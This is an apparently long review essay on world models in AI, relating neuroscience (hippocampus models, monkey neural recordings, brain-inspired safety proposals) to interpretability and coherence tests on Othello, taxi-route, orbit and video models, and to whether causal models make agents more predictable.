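The inventors of the transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, did not base it on the brain. Yet *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) showed that it is closely related mathematically to the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine. That model of the hippocampus keeps a code for location, g, separate from the sensory input there, x.

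The machine stores an experience by multiplying every element of x by every element of g, which gives a memory, p. To recall something, it compares a query, q, with all its stored memories and adds them up in proportion to their similarity:

recalled memory = Σᵢ (q · pᵢ) pᵢ.

If the query contains only the present location, gₜ, the similarity depends on how closely gₜ matches each earlier location code. Treating some leftover weights as a constant, α, we get

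recalled observation = α Σᵢ (gₜ · gᵢ) xᵢ.

This is nearly the same as attention, the central operation of a transformer. To process an item in a sequence, a transformer compares that item's "query" with the "keys" of other items, then averages their "values", giving more weight to better matches. Here the location codes are the queries and keys, and the observations are the values. The main remaining difference is that transformers rescale the similarities so that the weights add up to 1.

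Suppose an agent sees a cat, walks north and sees a dog, walks east and sees a frog, walks south and sees a pig, and then walks west. If its location code tracks these movements correctly, the code returns to its starting value and best matches the first memory, so the network predicts a cat.

Transformers usually have fixed codes for an item's position in a sequence. Whittington and colleagues instead let the network learn how each action should change the code. After training on many environments, some units in the code resembled grid cells, and some of the units that select memories resembled place cells. The network also learned much faster than the original machine. They stopped training it after 20,000 updates, while the original could take 50,000. However, they had not optimised the original and do not claim that the comparison was fair.

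They did not report a comparison with an ordinary transformer, so their result is better evidence that AI can improve a model of the brain than that evidence from the brain can improve AI.

### Comparing video models with a monkey's neurons

In *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation*, Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues (2023) asked which existing methods of predicting video most resemble what a brain does. They used recordings of 1,889 units in the frontal cortex from the experiment in which monkeys intercepted a hidden ball. The recordings covered 79 starting positions of the ball.

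None of the models had trained on this game. Each one received the frames up to the ball's disappearance and then continued its predictions while the ball was hidden. The researchers fitted weighted sums of the model's internal activity to each recorded unit and tested the fit on data they had held back. The scores below are correlations, expressed as percentages:

| Source of the predictions | Match to the neurons |
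|---|---|
| Models that predict pixels | 14–25% |
| Models that predict object slots | 14–23% |
| Predictors using encoders trained on still images | at most 30% |
| VC-1 and R3M, two video encoders for robotics, with no predictor | 19–25% |
| VC-1 and R3M with a predictor | 46–49% |
| The ball's true position | 51% |
| The ball's true position and velocity | 61% |

Like JEPA, the best models predicted future representations instead of pixels. But the choice of representation mattered a great deal. A third video encoder, VIP, had the same architecture as R3M and learned from the same video dataset, but with a different training objective, and it scored at most 18 per cent.

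The last two rows suggest that the score largely measures how well a model keeps track of the ball. A short list of numbers describing the ball matched the neurons better than any of the networks did. Models that matched the neurons better also tended to have more accurate information about the hidden ball (a correlation of about 0.70).

The ranking changed when the researchers had people and models watch the start of a simulated physical event and judge whether two objects would touch. People were right 74 per cent of the time. The pixel predictors came closest, at 61 to 63 per cent, although they had matched the monkeys' neurons poorly. Models with object slots did worst. Only the models based on VC-1 matched both the neurons and people's judgements reasonably well.

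Choosing a design by its resemblance to one set of neurons would therefore be risky. DINO-WM, which had the highest success rate on the block-pushing task Push-T, plans with representations from DINOv2, one of the still-image encoders that matched the monkeys' neurons poorly. The tasks are very different, but an engineer selecting encoders by their neural scores might have rejected DINOv2. Nayebi and colleagues used the recordings to rank finished models, not to train them, so their study can suggest designs to try but does not measure how much brain data would improve a design.

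### Similar activity can come from different mechanisms

A model can match the activity of neurons without working the way the brain does. Whittington and colleagues say their case for a link between transformers and the hippocampus is based on the mathematics, not on the resemblance between cells in the model and in the brain. But the mathematics links transformers only to a model of the hippocampus, and the hippocampus itself may work differently.

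Their paper also illustrates the problem. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine correctly predicted that grid cells would constrain where place cells fire when a rodent changes rooms, but the transformer version allows another explanation. Its memory-selecting cells change their firing locations at random, while other cells in the hippocampus could inherit their firing from grid cells. Averaged over all the cells, the recordings would show the same tendency, so we can't use them to determine which mechanism is right.

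One reply is to test models against specific effects instead of overall activity. In 2017, Caspar Schwiedrzik and Winrich Freiwald found that lower levels of a macaque's visual cortex inherit predictions from higher levels that recognise identity. *Local learning is all you need* (2026) applies this finding to networks based on predictive coding. It tests whether the networks' prediction error grows more over time after an unexpected identity than after an unexpected viewpoint. Fewer mechanisms should pass such a test than fit overall activity well.

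An engineer could also reply that the mechanism does not matter as long as the borrowed design works. The evidence would then have to come from how well the design performs.

### Game players with built-in knowledge

EMPA, the program whose theories Tomov and colleagues compared with brain scans, has a design based more on psychology than on how neurons work. It learns the theory of each game, but the form of the theory is built in. It also plans how to touch objects whose effects it hasn't yet learned.

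*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* measures learning efficiency as the share of a game's levels that a player completes, multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN, a standard deep-learning agent, took 250,000 steps to win two levels and won no others within a million steps. By this measure, EMPA was more than 1,500 times as efficient.

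EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. The Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. EMPA's efficiency depended on its deliberate exploration as well as its causal model. When the researchers replaced that exploration with mostly random actions, EMPA failed badly on many games.

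But EMPA had large advantages. It received a list of objects and their locations, so it did not have to find them in an image. It also wrote its theories in a simplified form of the language the designers used to write the games. This language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games with ten types of object, so EMPA still had a lot to learn, but a nearly correct theory was usually among its candidates. The researchers say they do not regard deep learning as a fair baseline. They used the comparison to estimate how much human-like prior knowledge might be worth. They leave open whether the approach would work in a world that fits EMPA's assumptions less well.

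Newer deep-learning systems have also weakened the contrast. Most of the language models that Botos and colleagues tested came closer than EMPA to matching people's pace on new levels. They did so without a built-in theory of games, though they had been trained on an enormous amount of text.

*AXIOM* (2025) offers a fairer comparison. AXIOM is an agent from the company VERSES that learns from pixels, using active inference and no neural network. Its world model has four parts:

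- The first groups pixels of similar colour and position into objects.
- The second assigns each object a type, based on its colour and shape.
- The third holds a collection of simple movements, such as falling or sliding, that all objects share.
- The fourth predicts the reward and which movement comes next, given the object's type, the nearest other object and the agent's action.

AXIOM adds a component when no existing one explains a new observation well. Every 500 frames it tries merging similar components, which lets it generalise. For example, after losing points when a ball hit the bottom of the screen in a few places, it can learn that it loses points wherever the ball hits the bottom edge.

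The researchers tested AXIOM on ten simple games, giving it and two deep-learning agents 10,000 steps in each. BBF learns without a world model, while DreamerV3 is an earlier version of the Dreamer system. These are the average total rewards over ten runs:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
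| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, by a wide margin in several. Its averages in Cross and Drive were lower than both rivals', although the paper claims that AXIOM did at least as well as both in every game. The rivals, both deep-learning agents, improved with more experience, so AXIOM's advantage is mainly that it learns faster.

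In active inference, the brain theory that AXIOM draws on, an agent plans for information as well as reward. The last column shows the results for a version of AXIOM without the information term. Its average reward was higher than the full version's in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Removing merging reduced the reward from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. Most of AXIOM's advantage therefore seems to come from its knowledge of objects and its ability to generalise, and little from planning for information.

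AXIOM's separate parts also helped when conditions changed. In one test on Explode, the objects' shapes or colours changed halfway through. New shapes caused little trouble, but new colours made AXIOM treat familiar objects as new types, and its performance dipped while it relearned how they move. Making it identify objects by shape could prevent this dip without changing what it knew about movement.

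The team designed these games itself, using plain coloured shapes that suit AXIOM's way of finding objects, and built in the basic assumptions by hand. The two programs are good evidence that, with the right assumptions, a program can learn from much less experience. These assumptions come mostly from research on how infants understand objects, and neither program needed recordings from neurons.

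### Three routes from neuroscience to safety

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, reviews ways neuroscience might make AI safer. Its starting point is that people are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they usually cope well with new situations, explore safely and can cooperate. Three of its seven proposals are most relevant to world models.

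The first concerns perception, since a planner that misperceives the present will predict the wrong future. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make a network label a chihuahua a microwave. The roadmap suggests building "sensory digital twins", networks that predict how an animal's neurons respond to images or sounds, and studying them to find out what makes animal perception robust. It estimates that predicting 80 per cent of the explainable variation in neurons' responses to natural images would take about 3 hours of recording from a macaque's primary visual cortex, or about 26 hours from V4, a higher visual area.

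Earlier studies used neural data as an additional training signal for image classifiers. Reported gains in accuracy on noisy or manipulated images ranged from 9 to 37 per cent, but most of the studies compared their networks with ones that had no special defences. The roadmap therefore includes a simulation with a stronger comparison. A robust network stood in for the brain, and a second network learned to imitate its internal activity as well as its answers. When the researchers attacked the second network with manipulated inputs, it got 62 per cent right, compared with 45 per cent without imitation. But adversarial training, which means training on manipulated examples, reached 68 per cent, and adding imitation raised that by at most about one point.

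In another simulation, noise in the imitated activity reduced the benefit and eventually removed it. This is a problem because real recordings are noisy. Mineault and colleagues call the direct path from neural data to robustness "rather narrow". They want recordings of how neurons respond to manipulated images, and comparisons with the best existing defences. They are more hopeful that understanding the brain will inspire new algorithms.

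A more ambitious proposal is to simulate a whole animal or person, including the body and its surroundings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2014 that detailed simulations of people might be safer than other forms of advanced AI, because we would understand them, they would share our values, and we could anticipate their arrival. The roadmap questions all three reasons. For example, a simulation might run too fast for us to follow, and it could inherit human aggression as well as kindness.

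Work on this route is still far from simulating a person. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to make a virtual rat imitate real rats' movements, and the network's activity came to resemble activity in the real rats' brains. Large models of neural activity mostly predict it from earlier activity. According to the roadmap, they leave out the loop in which behaviour changes the environment, which then changes what the animal senses. A model without this loop cannot predict the effects of actions, so it is not a world model in the narrow sense.

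The roadmap's proposal for better cognitive architectures is closest to this report's subject. It would scale up programs like EMPA, which have explicit assumptions and calculate with probabilities. The architectures could also include structural causal models. Because perception, prediction and decision-making would be separate modules, people could check each one and place safety limits between them. Writing such programs by hand is slow, so the roadmap proposes training neural networks to write them from data on human behaviour.

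Mineault and colleagues support this proposal with prototypes of its parts and with models that predict behaviour, including a language model fine-tuned on data from 160 psychology tasks. These results make the plan more feasible but do not test whether the finished system would be safer. Mineault and colleagues also say that researchers need much better data on how people handle changed conditions, because many psychology experiments keep conditions the same throughout.

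A later result has weakened one of their arguments. They cited the abstract puzzles of the ARC benchmark as a task on which people still had a large advantage, and which might therefore reveal useful human assumptions. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the Anthropic model of that name had scored 97.5 per cent on the benchmark's first version. Machines evidently did not need a brain-derived design to solve those puzzles. This result does not affect the case for separate modules that people can check.

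### People with good world models still do harm

One objection to all these proposals is that people have good world models and are still not very safe. Mineault and colleagues accept this, citing war, prejudice and failures to cooperate, and warn that simply copying the brain would reproduce human weaknesses as well as strengths. They propose copying only selected features, such as robust perception, cooperation and the ability to understand other minds.

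Selective copying is a reasonable answer for perception. If a self-driving car is trying to avoid pedestrians, being able to recognise them in fog makes it safer. Understanding other minds can help or harm people, since a con artist also needs to know what people believe and want. Selective copying works only if researchers can tell which parts of the brain produce good behaviour and separate them from the rest.

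### Knowledge and drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that the source of good behaviour lies outside the learned world model. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into two systems. The cortex, hippocampus and several other regions make up a learning system, which acquires its model of the world during life. The hypothalamus and brainstem form most of a steering system, whose circuits the genome largely specifies. These circuits generate drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain and, he thinks, the basis of compassion and other social instincts. An engineer who copied only the learning system would have a powerful learner but would still have to design its drives.

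An experiment that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013 illustrates the distinction between learned expectations and drives. Rats learned that a squirt of extremely salty water followed the appearance of a lever, and they turned away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted the salty water while short of salt. They still expected the same thing from the lever, but the change in their drives reversed their response to it.

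Artificial agents can also keep their world model separate from their goals. EMPA's designers note that they could easily give its planner new goals, such as losing a game as quickly as possible. The theory of the game that EMPA uses to win would work equally well for this goal.

Some psychologists would dispute how much of the world model is learned. Elizabeth Spelke and others argue that infants start with core knowledge of objects and agents, and both EMPA and AXIOM draw on this idea. But this makes little difference to Byrnes's conclusion, because core knowledge, for example that objects persist, doesn't give anyone a reason to be kind.

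A stronger objection is that knowledge and drives mix over time. The successor representation, for example, includes the animal's habits, which depend on what it has found rewarding. A model trained on human behaviour will likewise contain much information about what people value. This information could be very useful to a designer who wants an AI system to respect those values, but it does not make the system care about them, just as knowing what people value does not make a con artist care about it.

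If Byrnes is right, neuroscience could contribute more to safety by explaining social instincts than by supplying better world models. The roadmap separately proposes inferring the brain's reward functions, but Byrnes's account suggests why this will be hard. Compassion has to respond to another person's suffering, which the brain represents in a learned model, so the genome could not have labelled that representation in advance. Engineers who wanted to give an AI system a similar drive would have the same problem. They would have to find what represents suffering in the system's world model and keep the drive attached to it as the model changed.

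## Do today's AI systems have coherent world models?

Before engineers could attach a drive to whatever represents suffering in a system's world model, they would need a system whose world model is coherent. Researchers have three main ways to look for one:

- They can try to read the state of the world from the system's activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to an output.
- They can check whether its outputs fit a single consistent world.
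- They can change the task or the conditions and see whether the system adapts.

A system can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. The most detailed evidence comes from small networks trained on games, maps and orbits, because researchers know exactly what a correct model of each would contain.

### Reading a board from a network

In the board game Othello, each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before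 training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations, in this case whether each square is empty, black or white. At the best layer, a nonlinear probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 25 per cent when the same kind of probe was trained on an untrained network. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, was wrong at least 20 per cent of the time.

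Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board to choose moves, which the probe's accuracy alone doesn't show. They edited the activations until one disc changed colour in the probe's output. The network's predicted moves then fitted the edited board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions judged against the same board. The edits even worked for boards that no legal game could produce.

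A powerful probe might still work out the board by itself from a record of the moves, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely answered this objection with a linear probe that classified discs as "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view. The probe got up to 99.6 per cent of squares right, compared with about 75 per cent when it classified discs as black or white. Colour was harder because it depends on the combination of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot express. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc by adding a vector to the activations, with 0.10 errors per position.

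### Doubts about the board

The same researchers found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, which means the board does not explain everything the network does. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal moves, so the network may be using shortcuts. But edits to the board late in the game worked almost as well as before, so the network was still using the board too.

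Researchers who analysed the network in 2024 found many such shortcuts. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the network's estimate towards B4, C4 and D4 belonging to that player. This rule is often but not always right, and the network does not apply it elsewhere on the board. The board that a probe reads out may therefore combine many local guesses, with later layers correcting some of the mistakes.

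Probe accuracy can also be less impressive than it looks, because many discs never change colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how accurately one can guess the board without working out any captures, based mainly on who placed a disc on each square and when. Its nonlinear probe for black, white and empty was 89 per cent accurate, which closed only 45 per cent of the gap between this guess and perfect accuracy. The guess must therefore be about 80 per cent accurate. The evidence for a world model was strongest when the probe used "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

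Networks also seem to vary in whether they use the board that a probe finds. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found that the small change to a network's activations that would most affect the board probe was almost at right angles to the one that would most affect the predicted move, so changing the decoded board would hardly change the move. Training a network to make its board easier to decode also barely reduced illegal moves. Adding a readable world model to a system may therefore not make it reliable.

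Yuan and Søgaard (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned very similar features of the board. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than earlier work provided. The similarity makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one network, but different networks can learn the same shortcuts.

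All these studies test whether a model represents the state of the board, but a world model also has to represent how states change. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for signs of the game's rules in Othello-GPT. The model gave illegal moves a low probability, though this rose to 7.1 per cent by move 58. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move had broken.

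Cao and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labelled examples, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next. It scores a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They have not yet tested whether editing these signals would make the network break a particular rule.

### Good directions from a bad map

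In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether a network's outputs fit one consistent world. They generated routes between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was written as an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". They then trained transformers to predict the next direction.

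A network trained on the shortest routes found the shortest possible route for 97 per cent of new pairs of origins and destinations. Its next turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from its activations 91 per cent of the time.

But legal next steps are weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that always gives all seven columns equal probability will suggest a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it has no information about the board. This flaw can be detected only in sequences long enough to fill a column.

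A classic result in computer science, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, implies that such a sequence exists for any two genuinely different states. Some series of steps must be possible from one but not from the other. Vafa and colleagues based two tests on this idea, defining a state as an intersection plus a destination:

- **Compression.** They take two routes that lead to the same state. A coherent model should allow exactly the same continuations after both. The score is the average share of pairs for which it does.
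- **Distinction.** They take two different states and find the shortest continuations that are possible from one but not from the other. Recall is the share of these that the network also treats as possible from only that state. Precision is the share of the differences implied by the network that are real.

The network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1 per cent. A perfect map would score 1 on all three measures:

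| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersection probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also reconstructed the map that each network's routes implied. Their algorithm added a false street only when it could not otherwise account for a route. Even the map from the random-walk network had streets with impossible orientations, some of which would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. Occasional random errors would not explain this, because when the researchers added such errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

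Next, the researchers forced detours by replacing some of each network's turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. Replacing 1 per cent of turns reduced the shortest-route network's share of valid routes from 99 to 66 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent reduced it to 6 per cent. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 93 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced half its turns.

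So a network can give excellent directions without a coherent map. But the bad map may not have caused the failures on detours. A network trained only on shortest routes has had no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, a weakness it shares with behaviour cloning. The random-walk network also handled detours well, although its implied map was badly wrong too.

The random-walk network probably did better mainly because of its data. A driver's turns depend on the destination, so shortest routes show only a narrow selection of what is possible at each intersection. Random turns, like pushing a barometer's needle at random times, show what each action does in many different circumstances. Size alone does not explain the advantage, because the network trained on varied shortest routes was just as large and did almost as badly as the one trained on exact shortest routes.

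The same pattern appeared in Othello. A network trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, and still produced nearly perfect games when forced off its chosen moves. A network trained on championship games did badly on both metrics and failed immediately when forced off its chosen moves. Random games seem to be better for learning how the game works, even though expert games are better examples of how to win.

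Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, resulting in a compression score of only 0.21. Newer models reason much better, so this score is now mainly of historical interest, but the result shows that a model can solve puzzles perfectly while making inconsistent judgements about the same situation.

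### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that he could predict the planets' positions accurately by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies and r is the distance between them. His law also applies to problems other than orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law.

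They trained the transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then gave the network a small amount of data on a new task and examined how it generalised, a method they call an inductive bias probe. If the network's knowledge of orbits is organised around Newton's laws, it should be able to predict forces after seeing a few examples.

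The researchers fine-tuned the network on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and did not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true state of each system, so the search method did not cause the failure.

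Vafa and colleagues used a simpler version of the probe for Othello. They randomly labelled each board position 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on a small set of examples, and had it label other games. They repeated this with many random labellings and measured how consistently the network gave the same label to games that had reached the same board, and how well it separated games that had reached different boards. A perfect score on each measure is 1. The Othello-trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to use the board in new tasks.

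Instead, the networks tended to group boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong in ways that didn't affect which moves were legal. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this tendency to the part of the training signal that directly rewards features useful for the next move. The network can learn about other squares only indirectly, for example because that information will help with later moves. A network trained to predict may therefore lack the facts that a new task requires.

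In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the design of the orbit experiment partly caused its result. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from data which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which would make distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep errors from accumulating.

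The result then depended on how many earlier positions the network received. With 100, linear probes could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less precisely (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The network that received 100 positions predicted more accurately, so choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing the one that fits ellipses.

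It is not very surprising that the force appeared when the network could see only two positions. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only r(t) and r(t − Δt) has to compute something like a to predict the next position well. This shows that a suitable restriction can make a network represent a force, but not that the network could use the force for a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested.

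The distinction would matter if the system changed. If the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would be moving just fast enough to escape. Anyone who knows the law of gravity can work this out by changing the value for the Sun's mass, whereas an ellipse fitted to the planet's past positions would predict that the planet will keep orbiting. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues expect a force-based network to perform better in such unfamiliar conditions, but they present this as speculation.

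### Physics in video

Researchers cannot write down the complete state of a filmed scene, so they test video models by comparing the models' predictions with real footage or by checking whether the models can recognise impossible events. There is no standard test, and Zidan and colleagues list fragmented evaluation among the field's persistent problems.

*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025) describes Physics-IQ, a benchmark for which Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 physical events, such as objects colliding and liquids flowing. A video generator receives the start of an event and must continue it. The score depends on how closely the location, timing and amount of movement match the real video. A score of 100 means the two videos match as closely as two real recordings of the same event do. This standard is stricter than an ordinary human baseline, since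 few people could draw the next five seconds frame by frame.

The best model in the original study scored below 30. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, although its videos were the hardest to distinguish from real ones. Realistic images are therefore poor evidence of accurate physics, which matters because most people judge a video by how it looks. Later in 2025, the company Sand AI reported that its model MAGI-1 scored 56 when given a few seconds of video but only 30 when given a single frame, so seeing the motion evidently helps a great deal.

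Tests with impossible events borrow a method from research on infants, who look longer at things that surprise them. Researchers show a model matched videos in which, for example, an object either stays behind a screen or vanishes. The model passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible event. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues reported that Meta's V-JEPA was right 98 per cent of the time on IntPhys, an established test of this kind.

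Florian Bordes and colleagues then made a harder version, *IntPhys 2* (2025), with more complex scenes. Most of the models they tested scored about 50 per cent, which is chance, while people were almost always right. A high score on simple scenes had been a poor guide to performance on complex ones. These results are a baseline for video models released since, such as Genie 4, but do not measure how those models perform.

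A controlled experiment suggests one reason for such failures. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated balls that followed simple laws of motion. The generators were accurate in conditions similar to their training. But when trained only on slow and fast balls, they tended to make a medium-speed ball slow down or speed up to match a familiar example. They seemed to imitate the most similar training examples rather than apply a law.

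### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests AI systems on small games they have not seen before. The games have no instructions, so the player has to find out what the actions do and how to win. People can solve all of them. The score depends partly on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so blind trial and error is a poor strategy.

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the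 model.

This rapid progress is strong evidence against the view that systems built on language models cannot work out the rules of a new environment. To win efficiently, a player has to learn a lot about what its actions do. Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models does not guarantee that the player has learned much more, because the theorem requires competence at many different goals in the same environment, and each game mostly tests progress towards its own goal.

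A high score also doesn't show whether the model of the game is in the network's activations, in notes that the system writes as it plays, or in both. The large difference between the two harnesses suggests that access to earlier information matters a lot, so the score measures the network and its software together. A high score doesn't show that the model is coherent either, because a player can win with a partly wrong theory of a game if the errors don't affect the levels it has to complete. Researchers could test coherence by bringing the player to the same position through different routes and checking whether it predicts the same consequences, as Vafa and colleagues did with taxi routes.

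### What passing each test would show

Suppose a network predicts storms from a barometer's readings. If a probe can read the needle's position from the network's activations, the network contains that information. But this is only an association between the activations and the needle, and the network may not use that information to make its forecast.

If editing a network's representation of a barometer needle changes the network's forecast as expected, the representation has a causal effect on the forecast. But the network may still be wrong about what causes what in the world. It would pass this test even if it treated a falling needle as a cause of storms.

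Suppose a network makes the same predictions whenever two histories lead to the same state, and different predictions whenever the states differ in a way that matters. We can then predict its outputs by treating it as if it tracked those states, whatever happens inside it. If the test for this consistency includes randomly chosen actions, passing it is also evidence that the network predicts the effects of those actions correctly. Passing does not show what the network would predict if one of the world's rules changed.

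The meaning of a system's success at adapting depends on what the researchers change. A forced detour puts a taxi in an unusual place but leaves every street unchanged, so it does not test whether the network could handle a closed street. Fine-tuning and ARC-AGI-3 let a system learn, so success may mean that it can build a model quickly rather than that it already had one.

The strongest causal evidence would come from changing one mechanism and telling the system about the change without letting it retrain. If the storm-predicting network is told that somebody has pushed the needle down and keeps the probability of a storm at 0.3, it has distinguished an intervention from an observation in that case. Concluding from Richens and Everitt's theorem that it has a complete causal model would require showing that it copes with changes to every relevant variable. None of the experiments with Othello,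 taxi routes, orbits or video tested anything close to that.

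## Would a causal world model make an AI system's behaviour easier to predict?

If a future system could cope with changes to every relevant variable, and so had a complete causal model of its environment, its behaviour might be easier to predict. That would help people prevent harm. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Chung, Niekum and Krueger, gives the example of a self-driving car that is about to run a red light, where someone who can predict this can intervene in time.

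The argument that a causal model would help goes like this:

- An agent picks the action that it expects to serve its aims best.
- What it expects from each action depends on its causal model.
- When conditions change and the agent knows how, an observer can make the same change to that model, by replacing the equations for the mechanisms that have changed.
- So anyone who knows the agent's model and aims can work out what it will do in the new conditions, even if nobody has ever seen it act in them.

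Two harbourmasters face the same payoffs as before (plus or minus 10 for sending the boats out, 0 for keeping them in). One knows that storms move the barometer's needle, while the other thinks the needle causes storms. On ordinary days, both keep the boats in when the needle falls and send them out when it stays up.

Now somebody pushes the needle down and tells both harbourmasters. The first still puts the chance of a storm at 0.3 and sends the boats out, while the second puts it at 0.79 and keeps them in. Nobody could have predicted this difference just by watching them on ordinary days, but someone who knew what each of them believes could predict it easily. The second harbourmaster's model is wrong, but she is no less predictable to an observer who knows it.

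### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows the same problem in imitation learning. In its hypothetical example, two networks learn to drive by copying a person. Network A sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B sees only the road.

Both networks match the recordings well. On a real road, B drives well, but A brakes only when the light is already on. The light was an excellent predictor of braking in the recordings, but it is an effect of braking. When A is in control and a pedestrian steps out, the light is off, so A does not brake.

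De Haan and colleagues produced this kind of failure in simple control tasks and video games by letting the network see the expert's previous action. In Pong, this made the network better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing. They also cite another team's experiment in a realistic driving game. A network given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it, but its driving distance was 145 instead of 269, and it averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4.

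In that experiment, a tester who relied on the recordings would have picked the worse driver. Knowing that network A brakes in response to the light, the tester could have predicted its failure before it drove on the road.

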